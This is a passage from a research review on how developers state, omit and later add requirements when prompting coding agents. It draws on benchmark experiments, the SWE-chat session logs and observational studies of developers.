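Pasted text probably explains much of this. Under Kim and colleagues' instructions for sorting benchmark issues, the problem statement includes any output or error messages. If the same rule applied to the real prompts, "fix this" typed above 200 lines of error log would count as a very long prompt containing only a problem statement. A few such prompts can raise the average a lot. Suppose nine users type 400 characters each and a tenth pastes in a log and sends 10,700. The average is 1,430, though no prompt is close to that length. Kim and colleagues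 give no median and don't measure how much of the text was pasted.

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median length of 390 characters for task descriptions in CursorBench, the company's internal benchmark, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. CursorBench tasks come from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers, who know their codebase well, so other people may need more words.

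A 390-character prompt can give the agent more information than its length suggests. In one CursorBench task, an engineer reports that a scoring job succeeded on its second and third attempts but still ended with a failure message. The engineer's request is only a few lines long, but it links to 35 lines of a source file and to the production logs. A build tool had caused the fault by translating one declaration in a way that let an old error persist into later attempts. The engineer left out the cause because they didn't know it, but they used the links to show the agent where to look.

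Project files can also provide information that would otherwise go in the prompt. In one project where the agent loaded prepared background documents, more than 80 percent of the 2,801 human prompts had 100 words or fewer (*Codified Context*, 2026). These prompts include later turns, which are often short anyway.

A prompt's length doesn't predict success very well either. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a numerical computing framework, found no consistent relation between the length of a task description and the pass rate up to about 2,700 characters. Beyond that, four of the seven agents did much worse. Codex 5.3's pass rate, for example, fell from 48 to 12 percent, but Claude 4.7's rose from 58 to 74 percent. The longest descriptions typically set out designs with many parts, so the tasks themselves are harder. Comparing different tasks therefore can't separate the effect of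 the description from the difficulty of the work.

### Removing information while the task stays the same

Kim and colleagues avoided that problem by writing a "family" of versions for each task. The versions have the same code, reference solution and hidden tests, and differ only in the request.

Kim and colleagues wanted to remove information without inventing any, so they could only use tasks whose description contained every category. Of the 1,229 tasks, 302 qualified. Another 101 tasks were bug reports that lacked only the environment, which the researchers copied from the container the agent would work in. They discarded 22 of these 403 tasks after quality checks, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The selection didn't favor easy tasks, since DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9 percent of the chosen tasks in their original form and 63.0 percent of the rest.

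GPT-5.4 then split each description into the categories without changing the sentences. In a separate step, it reworded the sentences to match the style of real prompts, 87 percent of which were casual and about half of which contained instructions such as "fix this". It left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. Two people checked samples from each stage, and a second model, validated against human judgments, checked every task.

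The main test set, RealSWE-Bench, uses one version of each task. Roughly three quarters contain only the problem statement, and the rest contain just the problem statement and additional information, as in real prompts. Seven models attempted every task three times, using the same simple harness that only let them run shell commands.

All seven models resolved fewer tasks than with the original descriptions. The average loss was 6.4 percentage points, or about 14 percent of each model's original score. Bug fixes fell by 9.1 points and feature requests by 3.7. The cost per task also rose for six of the models, by 6 percent on average, so the agents seem to have spent some extra effort searching for the missing information without finding enough of it.

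Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro also moved from fourth place to second in the ranking, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. But the two models' scores are close under both conditions, so their order is not a strong reason for a buyer to choose one over the other.

### Which omissions matter

Kim and colleagues next ran four of the models on a series of versions with less and less information. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of the seven, on the 192 bugs:

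| What the request contains | Resolve rate | Bugs fixed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 59.4% | 114 |
| All five kinds of information, reworded | 57.8% | 111 |
| The same without additional information | 55.9% | 107 |
| Also without the environment | 56.6% | 109 |
| Also without reproduction steps | 56.6% | 109 |
| Also without the desired behavior, leaving only the problem statement | 48.1% | 92 |

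The model fixed about three fewer bugs when the request was reworded, and another two fewer when three categories of information were removed. When the desired behavior was also removed, it fixed about 16 fewer.

The other three models followed the same pattern. Removing the desired behavior lowered the resolve rate by 7.1 to 8.9 points, and the drop was statistically significant for each of the four. The order of removal doesn't explain the drop. Kim and colleagues ran the two DeepSeek models with and without the desired behavior in five combinations with the other categories, and including it raised the resolve rate by 6.4 to 10.4 points every time.

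Style made little difference. Rewording the bug reports left the average resolve rate unchanged, and rewording the feature requests lowered it by 1.8 points, with no significant change for any model. Users therefore have little reason to write to an agent as formally as they would to a project's maintainers.

Removing reproduction steps and environment details caused no measurable loss, but the agents worked in a container where the bug occurred and could reproduce it themselves. For as many as 101 of the bugs, the environment details had come from that same container, so the agent could have looked them up. A developer whose program crashes only on a customer's old phone should mention the phone, because the agent may not be able to discover that itself. The experiment could also have missed small effects. For example, the confidence interval for removing additional information from DeepSeek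 V4 Pro's requests runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 0.5.

The evidence on motivation is weaker than the evidence on desired behavior. Removing the reason for a feature lowered the resolve rate by 3.4 points on average, but most of that drop came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1. The other three models lost 1.8 to 2.8 points, and none of those drops was significant. Across all four models, one test found an effect barely distinguishable from zero, and another found no significant effect (p = 0.076). Motivation may help an agent choose between designs, but four models on 189 tasks are not enough to show this reliably.

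Kim and colleagues explain the difference between bugs and features by what the problem statement already contains. Someone who asks for a feature has to describe the desired behavior, while someone who reports a bug can describe only what went wrong. That is plausible, but the SWE-Bench Pro requirements offer another explanation. In a bug report, the annotators' list would mostly count as desired behavior, and would disappear along with it. In a feature request it would mostly count as part of the feature and stay. Some of the eight points may therefore be the value of knowing what the tests check, which no real user can supply. Calculating the loss for the SWE-bench Verified bugs alone would help to settle this, because those tasks never had such a list. (The function names that some tests demand are a separate matter, since Kim and colleagues gave those to the agent in every version where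 the benchmark supplied them.)

Even if the eight-point drop does reflect what users leave out, it doesn't show that they are wrong to omit it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's resolve rate without a description of the desired behavior was 85 percent of its rate with one, which corresponds roughly to a *p* of 0.85 in the previous section's model. At that value, a user who notices 90 percent of the agent's misses can skip the sentence about desired behavior, but one who notices only 70 percent should write it. The times in that calculation were invented, but it shows that the decision depends on how many misses the user notices as well as on the drop in the resolve rate.

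The experiment also ends after one message. In a real session, a user who saw the wrong fix could say what they had wanted, so some of the failures would be corrected in an extra turn. But the person who wrote the original issue had already worked out the desired behavior, so deleting it from the request imitates a user who knows the requirement and leaves it unsaid. Kim and colleagues recognize that some users omit the intended behavior because it is unclear to them, and suggest that agents ask for it. A user who has no answer yet would benefit less from that question than one might expect from this experiment.

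### Other ways to make benchmark requests realistic

*Saving SWE-Bench*, by Spandan Garg, Benjamin Steenhoek and Yufan Huang, also rewrites existing benchmark tasks to resemble what developers type, using patterns from real interactions. Kim and colleagues object that its rewriting changes several properties of a request at once. If an agent does worse on a request that is shorter, more casual and missing its reproduction steps, nobody can tell which change was responsible. The results in the table above suggest that tone would rarely be the cause.

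CursorBench uses real requests instead of rewriting old issues. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces committed code back to the agent request that produced it, pairing each prompt with the solution the developer kept. The changes are also larger than in most public benchmarks, with a median that Cursor puts at 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart. Cursor uses agents as graders because a short request allows many valid solutions.

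CursorBench is better evidence of what developers ask for than of how their omissions affect results. No complete version of each request exists for comparison, so a low score could reflect a vague prompt or a hard task. The tasks are also private. Epoch AI, a research organization, republishes the scores from Cursor's public leaderboard, but outsiders can't inspect the prompts or the grading. Cursor also ranks its own models on the benchmark.

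Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes another benchmark with deliberately short requests, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's guidelines on tests and style, as a human contributor would. The benchmark therefore separates what the user must say about each task from what the project can state once for all tasks, a distinction that can't be seen from prompt length alone.

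The closest experiment to the one in RealSWE is by Pu and colleagues, who remove details from complete tasks, as described in the first section. They sort the details into four kinds: the goal, the constraints on how to reach it, the inputs to use, and background context. In one office task, the original request is to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The version without the goal still names both files and the output columns but leaves out what to calculate.

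They also made 100 incomplete versions of 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Four models solved an average of 91 percent of the complete tasks in at least one of three attempts, and 73 percent of the incomplete ones. Every model did worst when the goal was missing, with success rates between 57 and 64 percent. When a constraint was missing, the rates ranged from 66 to 82 percent. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding about desired behavior, since performance in both experiments suffered most when the request didn't say what the result should be. The evidence here is weaker than theirs because the versions without a goal and those without a constraint come from different sets of tasks.

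The fall from 91 to 73 percent depends on the mix of versions Pu and colleagues chose, so it isn't an estimate of how much ordinary omissions lower performance. They took 31 versions on which agents had always failed in trial runs, 34 with varying results and 35 on which agents had reliably filled in the missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 45 percent of the 31 hardest versions. GPT-5.2 solved none of them, as one would expect if the labels came from its own runs.

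### Stronger models

Kim and colleagues tested seven models in RealSWE, none of which was among the leaders at the time, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to stronger models. Among these seven, better models were no less affected. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 8.0 points overall, while MiniMax M3, the weakest, lost 4.0, which is also a smaller share of its original score.

Frontier models show signs of coping better. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a member of Cursor's staff says that Claude Fable 5 did so well on CursorBench's ambiguous tasks that the team became suspicious of the result. This is a customer's account on the model seller's own website, and it doesn't compare complete and incomplete requests.

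Wu and colleagues tested newer models by giving 11 agents 72 bug-fixing tasks, each beginning with a short message in the style of a real user. The best agent after one turn, running Claude Fable 5.1, had resolved 31.9 percent of the tasks. By the eighth turn, an agent running GPT-6-Astra had resolved 81.9 percent, so the models could resolve most of the tasks once they had more information.

The sparse opening message doesn't account for all of that difference. In addition, 22 of the tasks had a second, related bug with its own follow-up information, and after a failed turn the simulated user could point out what was still broken. The other 50 tasks come from published single-turn benchmarks, which already have full descriptions. Running the same agents once on those descriptions would show how much worse a frontier model still does when the user leaves things out.

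## How requirements arrive in later turns of recorded sessions

The experiments on opening prompts stop after one message, but recorded sessions show what users said next. The largest public collection is SWE-chat, from which Kim and colleagues took their 718 prompts. Users in SWE-chat push back after nearly half of the agent's turns, but it is much harder to tell from a transcript whether they are asking for something they wanted from the start.

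### How SWE-chat collects and labels sessions

Developers opt in by installing Entire's logging tool, which saves their sessions to a separate branch of the project's repository. When a developer commits code, the tool creates a checkpoint that links the commit to the session and records which lines the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories with these records, remove personal details and passwords, and add the sessions to the dataset. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with 229,000 user prompts. About 69 percent of the data comes from Claude Code.

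Several papers still rely on the April release, which gives different results:

| Measure | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| User prompts | About 63,000 | About 229,000 |
| Claude Code turns followed by pushback | 39% | 45.7% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 3.3–6.0%, depending on how much code the agent writes | 4.5% |
| Claude Code turns with a clarifying question | 1.4% | About 3% |
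| Interrupted turns in which the last step was presenting a plan | 32% | 14.7% |

The higher pushback figure is more likely due to the wider range of projects than to a drop in user satisfaction, because the rate within the September data stayed fairly stable from January onward.

Most failed sessions are missing from both releases. If a user gives up and throws away everything the agent wrote, there is usually no commit and so no public record. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 65.9 if unrecorded complete failures made up 10 percent of all sessions, and 51.2 if they made up 30 percent. The missing sessions may well include many users who never managed to explain what they wanted, or who saw the result and realized they didn't want it.

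Many sessions also have few later turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 others from public repositories. The median session had five user messages in Claude Code, one in Codex, and three in code editors such as Cursor. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found three or more user messages in only a third of sessions. Not all later messages concern requirements. In SWE-chat, 18.2 percent of prompts ask the agent to explain existing code, and 12.6 percent ask for help with version control.

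Language models labeled the sessions and prompts. For each kind of label, two of the researchers wrote definitions, labeled ten examples together and labeled another 90 separately. After settling their disagreements, they used the 100 labels to choose a model. The two researchers had initially agreed on whether a message was pushback at all in 94 percent of cases, and the chosen model matched their final answer in 79 percent. A stronger model reached 83 percent but cost much more to run because it had to process the whole session up to each message.

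### Users who refine and users who change direction

For each session, a model also chose the type that best described the user's behavior. An expert nitpicker keeps the same goal and precisely corrects how the agent carries it out. A vague requester describes the goal broadly and leaves most decisions to the agent. A mind changer shifts the overall goal or reverses earlier instructions.

Expert nitpickers are the most common type, at 39.2 percent of sessions, according to the SWE-chat project's website, *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026). Mind changers account for 4.6 percent of "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent writes at least 99 percent of the committed code, and 8.0 percent of other sessions. Vague requesters and sessions that fit none of the three types make up the rest, a little over half of all sessions.

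Users can discover new wishes along the way without counting as mind changers, because a mind changer has to change the goal. In one published example, a user first wants to hide a command and then decides to remove it. A user who sees a finished page and realizes that the totals belong at the top still has the same goal, and would count as an expert nitpicker. Most unformed requirements could therefore fall under expert nitpicking, along with the unsaid ones, so the share of mind changers doesn't show how many users discover new wishes.

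The label for vague requesters has a similar problem. The model is instructed to apply it to users who mostly reply with short confirmations or pick from the agent's options. But a user who picks the second of three designs has stated a requirement, even if the agent wrote the options.

The types are also rough. The model's labels matched the researchers' final labels in 69 of 100 sessions, so a type as rare as the mind changer could be mostly mislabeled sessions. On average, a user's most common type accounts for about three quarters of their sessions, so people don't always behave the same way across sessions.

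A session from the open-source project Marin is an example of nitpicking. Job names included a hash, a short code computed from the job's arguments, and the user asked for a short random identifier instead. This was a material change, because running the same job twice would produce the same hash but two different random identifiers. The agent put the new code in a small separate function. The user told it not to, and the agent moved the code to where it was used. The user then asked it to change `DEFAULT_JOB_NAME` to "remote_job".

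The user complained about a separate function that didn't exist until the agent wrote it. If they dislike such functions in general, the requirement was unsaid, and a line in the project's instructions could have prevented the problem. If they disliked only this one, the requirement was unformed. The last message could mean renaming the constant or changing its value, although the quotation marks suggest the value.

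The Marin user's messages are only a few words long, which seems to be typical. Raghavendra and colleagues modeled their simulated user on the expert nitpickers in vibe-coding sessions, and they describe these users' messages as short, casual and direct.

### What pushback includes

Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. A rejection refuses the work without saying what to do instead, and a failure report says that something is broken. Corrections include pointing out that the agent changed the wrong file, supplying missing context and changing the requirements. The 45.7 percent therefore doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes or how often users think of new requirements.

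It also leaves out many new requirements. The labeling model's instructions list "good, also add unit tests" and "change the button color to blue" as examples of messages that are not pushback, even though both add a condition the software must meet. In the Marin session, the first two requests would probably count as pushback and the third probably wouldn't, but all three tell the agent something new.

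Labeling errors add to the uncertainty. If the model mislabels 21 percent of messages and every error goes in the same direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 67 percent. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably much closer to 45.7 percent. Still, a difference of a few points between two groups of users would be weak evidence that the groups really differ.

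In the April data, pushback was most common in prompts about the visible part of an application, at 75 percent. That fits Brooks's argument that people can't picture software before they use it. But agents may also make more mistakes in this kind of work, because they can't always see how a page looks or moves.

A user's message can both correct the agent and supply missing information, as in a SWE-chat session about an app called LuminTime. The user asked the agent to fix cards that were slow to appear in a list. The agent changed the delay between one card and the next, and the user replied that the slow part was the animation of the container around them. The user may have known this from the start and left it out, or may have realized it only when the agent's change made no difference. Either way, the agent could have checked which animation was slow before editing. The session ended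 without a solution.

Tang and colleagues tried to separate the causes of such breakdowns. They used GPT-5.4 to search the 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work. In a second pass, the model discarded 46 percent of these episodes, including some in which it had flagged the agent's behavior but the developer hadn't complained. Among the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38 percent and misread the developer's intent in 27 percent. In 44 percent of the misreadings, the developer had left an important detail out of the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted separate numbered pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the reader scrolled.

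About 12 percent of all episodes therefore involve both a misreading and a gap in the request, while violations of explicit constraints are about three times as common. This suggests that much of the friction in recorded sessions has little to do with unstated requirements. For example, a more complete opening prompt would not help when an agent asks for confirmation again after the user has told it not to.

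These proportions are a poor measure of how often requirements arrive late. Tang and colleagues start from complaints, so they don't count a requirement that a user adds without complaining after seeing a good first version. Some of the constraints that agents violated may also have come up only in later turns. The causes are hard to identify even for people. Two researchers who labeled the causes of 100 episodes chose exactly the same labels for only 65 percent of them.

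Users also correct some of the agent's work without sending a message. In the September release of SWE-chat, users deleted 29.8 percent of the code that agents produced in sessions where the agent wrote at least part of the committed code. A user who deletes an unwanted function may be enforcing a requirement they never stated.

### Interruptions and plans

Users interrupt Claude Code before it finishes in 4.5 percent of turns, and many of these interruptions come just after it presents a plan. In the April data, leaving plan mode made up 0.4 percent of the agent's recorded actions but was the last action in 32 percent of interrupted turns. In September, the share was 14.7 percent of interrupted turns, or about one in 150 of all turns. Plans still seem to be a common point for users to redirect the agent.

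If users omit requirements because they can't tell what the agent needs to know, reading its plan should prompt them to add some. But when a user interrupts after reading a plan, we can't tell from the interruption alone whether they remembered a requirement, formed a new preference while reading or thought the plan was bad.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, which Claude grouped by apparent reason. In 32 percent, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In only 5 percent, users were changing their requirements mid-task.

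The true share of unformed requirements may be higher than 5 percent, because a user who forms a requirement while watching the agent work will often phrase it as a correction, such as "no, put it at the top". Claude judged from the session alone, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check its judgments.

Anthropic also found that users interrupt more as they gain experience, from about 5 percent of turns after ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. They also increasingly let Claude act without step-by-step approval. The company attributes this to experienced users no longer checking every action in advance and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, they should state more of their requirements while the agent is working.

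### How often agents ask first

The two sources disagree about whether agents ask clarifying questions more often than users interrupt them. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asks a clarifying question in about 3 percent of turns, and users interrupt it in 4.5 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude asks more often than users interrupt. Both rates rise with task complexity, and Claude asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, puts the rates for the most complex tasks at 16.4 percent of turns for clarifying questions and 7.1 percent for interruptions.

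The definitions may account for part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with Claude Code's question tool, which shows the user a set of options. If they count only uses of that tool, they miss any question that the agent types at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had Claude judge why the agent had stopped, which could capture both. Its list of reasons is also broad:

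| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first and third reasons clearly concern what the user wants, and together they make up 48 percent of stops. If the five reasons occur in the same proportions within the 16.4 percent, Claude asks about requirements in about 8 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, including about 2 percent where it asks about a vague or incomplete request. These estimates are rough because Anthropic doesn't say whether the two counts cover the same stops.

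Plans could also widen the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that plan mode may affect how often Claude stops. If Anthropic's data counts a plan as a request for approval, and SWE-chat counts the user's rejection of that plan as an interruption, the same event raises the agent's figure in one source and the user's in the other.

How often agents ask questions also depends on the type of work. In the September SWE-chat data, agents ask in 6.8 percent of turns that involve writing or restructuring code, but in only 2.7 percent of those that involve explaining or testing it. Many requests for explanations will therefore lower the average over all turns. The sources also cover different people and periods. Anthropic's data come from general users of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, while SWE-chat's come from developers who agreed to publish their sessions and cover January to September 2026.

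None of this shows whether Claude asks the right questions. Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A low rate of questions could mean that agents guess too often, or that the repository usually contains the answer.

### Tracing requirements to the messages behind them

In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a finished task was in the opening prompt, which counts of pushback and questions don't show directly. They ran SessionFarmer, a program that turns recorded sessions into benchmark tasks, on the April release of SWE-chat and on sessions from a project at their own company.

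SessionFarmer first works out which conversations led to which code. Entire's tool links a commit to every session open at the time, including unrelated ones, and a single piece of work can extend over several sessions. The program groups successive commits that are at most 24 hours apart and share a session. A language model then compares each session with the code changes, and the program keeps the session only if three separate judgments agree that it contributed. The model then divides the commits twice into pieces of work with one goal each, and the program keeps only the pieces that are the same both times.

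For each piece, another model reads the complete sessions and writes a list of requirements, citing the messages that support each one. A requirement must come from the developer's instructions or from an agent's proposal that the developer explicitly approved. The model uses the final code only to check which requested behaviors the developer and agent completed. Lu and colleagues describe a developer who starts with a broad aim, accepts the agent's plan in the third turn, adds an edge case in the eighth and withdraws a requirement in a second session. The list would contain everything except the withdrawn requirement.

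In 87.6 percent of the 298 tasks, at least one requirement is supported by a user message after the opening prompt. A task with ten requirements counts even if a later message supports only one of them. That message may also be just a "yes" to a plan in which the agent proposed the requirement. Lu and colleagues also excluded tasks with fewer than 100 lines of changed non-test code, and small fixes probably leave less room for later additions.

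In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues measured how much information the later messages add. They built a reference list of requirements for 54 of the public tasks from the whole record and the final code. They then had the model write the task description again from less of the conversation, and counted how many of the listed requirements the new description fully covered.

| What the model could read | 34 tasks with several sessions | 20 tasks with one session |
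|---|---|---|
| The first message | 26% | 49% |
| The first session | 54% | 78% |
| The whole record | 75% | 78% |

Even with the whole record, the model didn't find 100 percent of the requirements. Lu and colleagues attribute this to strict grading of partly stated requirements and to reference items that didn't involve changing code. The model found about a third as many requirements in the first message as in the whole record for tasks with several sessions, and a little under two thirds as many for tasks with one. The single-session figure is the better guide to ordinary work because 86 percent of the tasks took only one session, though it is based on just 20 tasks.

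The 34 longer tasks included 40 later sessions, 33 of which substantially changed the requirements. Lu and colleagues assigned each later session one or more roles. Of all the roles assigned, 36.8 percent were adding new behavior, 27.6 percent were modifying or replacing an earlier requirement, and 18.4 percent were clarifying a condition or constraint. Only 11.9 percent were purely carrying out, confirming or passing on what was already settled.

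These later requirements also led to new code. When a larger share of the requirements came up only in later sessions, a larger share of the final code also tended to first appear in those sessions (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

Replaced requirements are the best evidence in these data that users learn what they want along the way, because the user had already stated something different. But a developer might also replace a requirement because the agent couldn't make the first approach work. Requests for new behavior are even harder to interpret. A user who asks for an export button in the second session may have just thought of it, or may have planned from the start to get the table working first. Lu and colleagues can identify the message in which a requirement appeared, but not when the user first thought of it.

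Four of the original developers checked the accuracy of 28 of the 56 company tasks that SessionFarmer reconstructed, with two reviewers for each task. They accepted the boundaries of the work in 94.6 percent of reviews. In the 52 reviews that went on to the task description, they accepted every description and rated 84.6 percent as exact matches. This is good evidence that SessionFarmer recovers what developers ended up asking for. But the reviewers already knew how the work had turned out, so their agreement doesn't show that they could have written the descriptions before the first message.

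### CropChat

Lu and colleagues turned the public sessions into CropChat, a single-turn benchmark of 242 tasks from 61 repositories. Its task descriptions average 374 words. The agent's code must pass both hidden tests and a quality review by a language model.

Kimi K3 in Codex, the best of 12 combinations of model and harness, solved 39.3 percent of the tasks on an average attempt. For 26 percent of the tasks, none of the 36 attempts succeeded. The work therefore isn't easy for these agents even when the later requirements are collected into one message, although the four models tested didn't include the strongest available, such as GPT-6 Astra.

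Some of the failures are due to flaws in the tests. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge solutions to 30 tasks whose tests they had revised to make them fairer. It judged about 57 percent of the solutions by GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex to be correct, while 48 percent passed the revised tests. The tests rejected a third of the solutions it considered correct and accepted a quarter of those it considered wrong.

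## What developers do and say when they are observed or asked

Recorded sessions rarely show why users did what they did, so researchers have also observed, interviewed and surveyed developers. A remark made during the work is usually better evidence of what a developer wanted than an answer given weeks later.

Much of this research builds on *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022), a study from before coding agents. It observed 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as they typed. The programmers worked in two modes. In acceleration, they knew what they wanted to write and used Copilot to write it faster. In exploration, they were unsure how to proceed and used its suggestions to look for options. This resembles the difference between unsaid and unformed requirements, but a programmer who is exploring may know exactly what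 the program should do and be unsure only how to code it.

### Handing over a whole task or one step at a time

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (*Sharp Tools*, 2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent for about an hour each. The developers worked on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. They dropped four for outside reasons and were satisfied with the result on 16 of the other 29. Some developers gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others split it into steps and asked for one at a time.

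| | Whole issue at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Requests for code that included the developer's own knowledge of the project | 47% | 64% |
| Issues resolved | 38% | 83% |

One developer said they would give the agent a self-contained issue all at once but guide it through one that touched many parts of the code. If the other developers chose the same way, handing over whole issues did worse even though those issues were easier. But there were so few issues that a few different outcomes would narrow the gap considerably. Most of the developers were also new to agents, and they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far less capable than current models.

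The developers shared project knowledge that wasn't in the issue more often after seeing the agent's work. They included it in 49 percent of prompts asking for new code and 65 percent of prompts asking for corrections. For example, one told the agent that the project doesn't usually set an upper bound and that 3.10 should be fine. Such knowledge comes from earlier work on the project, so many of these late additions were probably things the developers already knew but hadn't said. Kumar and colleagues recorded when developers shared this knowledge but didn't ask why they waited. The researchers suggest that developers can't easily foresee which knowledge will matter, and that writing it all down would be tedious.

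Experienced developers also split up work they have already planned in detail. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each on tasks of their own choosing, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. The longest prompt or plan from each observed developer ranged from 43 to 917 words, with a median of 189. Two plans had about 70 steps, but the developers who wrote them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another developer described a new feature in detail, listed three steps, and told the agent to do only the first.

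A later message asking for step two could look like a new request in a log, even though that developer already wanted it. Developers may also keep tasks small because of risk. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), participants working on production software for companies usually delegated only small, well-defined tasks.

### The reasons developers give

These studies mostly covered related questions, such as how people prompt and when they intervene, so the evidence on why people leave requirements out comes largely from passing remarks.

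Developers consider the effort of explaining things to an agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026, and 38 percent said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. One complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". Four of the 13 developers in the observation study edited the agent's code by hand, and one said this avoided having to explain everything again later. But these people were deciding whether to use the agent at all, so their answers don't show that anyone left out a known requirement to save typing.

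Some evidence suggests that people leave out information they expect the agent to have. In *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025), developers wrote more detailed prompts for their company's internal code. One explained that language models have information about public packages but not about this code. This fits Grice's theory, since the developers added what they thought the listener lacked. The finding doesn't show that they correctly judged how the model would fill in what they left out.

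The best evidence of programmers not yet knowing what they want comes from recordings of self-described vibe coding. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analyzed five videos, about eight and a half hours long altogether, of programmers thinking aloud while they built software. Most had clear goals before the first prompt, but their ideas grew in every project. One realized while testing a chat application that it needed a stop button. Another, trying to describe a matchmaking feature, asked how the AI could give her what she wanted "if I don't even know?"

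Programmers in the videos sometimes noticed late that the agent had missed a requirement they already had. One saw that the agent had built a website without a login button, though he had chosen the login method before he started. He had probably taken the button for granted.

In a video outside the main sample, a user wanted exchange rates for a range of dates but asked only for historical rates. The agent built a date picker for a single day, and the user accepted it. When the user later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the application, the new code again fetched only one day, and the user blamed the earlier code.

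Other remarks suggest that users couldn't tell what information the agent needed. One programmer was disappointed after giving the agent a very brief request and said, "I should have been more clear here." Another struggled to describe where the arrows in a diagram should go.

Some short prompts are deliberate tests. The programmer who regretted being unclear also said that he starts with "very dumb questions" and adds detail if the model gets confused. His two comments suggest different reasons for similar prompts, so even a user's own account may not settle why they left something out. Several participants in *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of people generating 3D scenes, also began with minimal descriptions to see how the system would respond. A quick first attempt might tell users testing a system this way more about it than a clarifying question would.

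The videos show what can happen but not how often it happens, because the programmers were performing for an audience and Sarkar and Drosos favored recordings in which people talked a lot about their work. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) also notes that the findings come only from expert programmers. Vibe coding can open software development to people without formal training, according to *Good Vibrations?* (2025). These people may leave different things out of their requests than experts do. An expert might omit a project convention because it seems obvious, while a beginner might not know that such conventions exist.

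### When researchers supply the requirements

Laboratory studies give everyone the same tasks, which makes people easier to compare. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025) asked eight graduate students and eight professional developers to complete three tasks each, such as building a calculator or changing an existing program. Of the participants' 48 prompts, 98 percent said what the program should do, but only 19 percent mentioned error handling and 6 percent gave examples that could serve as tests.

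The participants don't seem to have been rushing, since they spent 45 percent of their prompt-writing time pausing. But nobody was going to rely on the calculator, so the participants had little reason to care how it handled bad input. A developer who had to maintain the program might have said more. The study also used older tools, one running GPT-3.5. It recorded what people omitted but did not establish why.

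*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) gave ten experienced developers a more realistic job, adding features to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines. They had up to two and a quarter hours and used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from a document that described the required behavior. The researchers analyzed 380 prompts and grouped the developers by how many of 136 tests their code passed and how well they could explain their work.

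The four developers who did well on both measures passed 104.5 tests on average, and 42 percent of their prompts described what they wanted in terms of the interface. The four who did poorly on both passed 43.5. They wrote more about implementation, and 30 percent of their prompts spelled out data values, state and rules. A developer who is stuck may write more detail, so this doesn't show that detail is harmful. Qiao and colleagues didn't analyze the order of events or ask why people worded their prompts as they did. Because the document supplied the requirements, the study is better evidence of how developers pass requirements on than of how they form them.

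### How closely developers check the result

Short prompts are safer for users who notice the agent's mistakes. In *Sharp Tools*, developers read the code changes after 67 percent of the responses that included changes. In the later observation study, nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change, and all nine were working within their expertise. Three others, who were doing unfamiliar work, sometimes did not read the code and instead watched the agent's decisions and the program's output.

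An observer may make people more careful than usual. In the 2026 survey, which had no observer and relied on self-reports, 52 percent of agent users said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, and 63 percent said they compared the output with the requirements. But 51 percent said they found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

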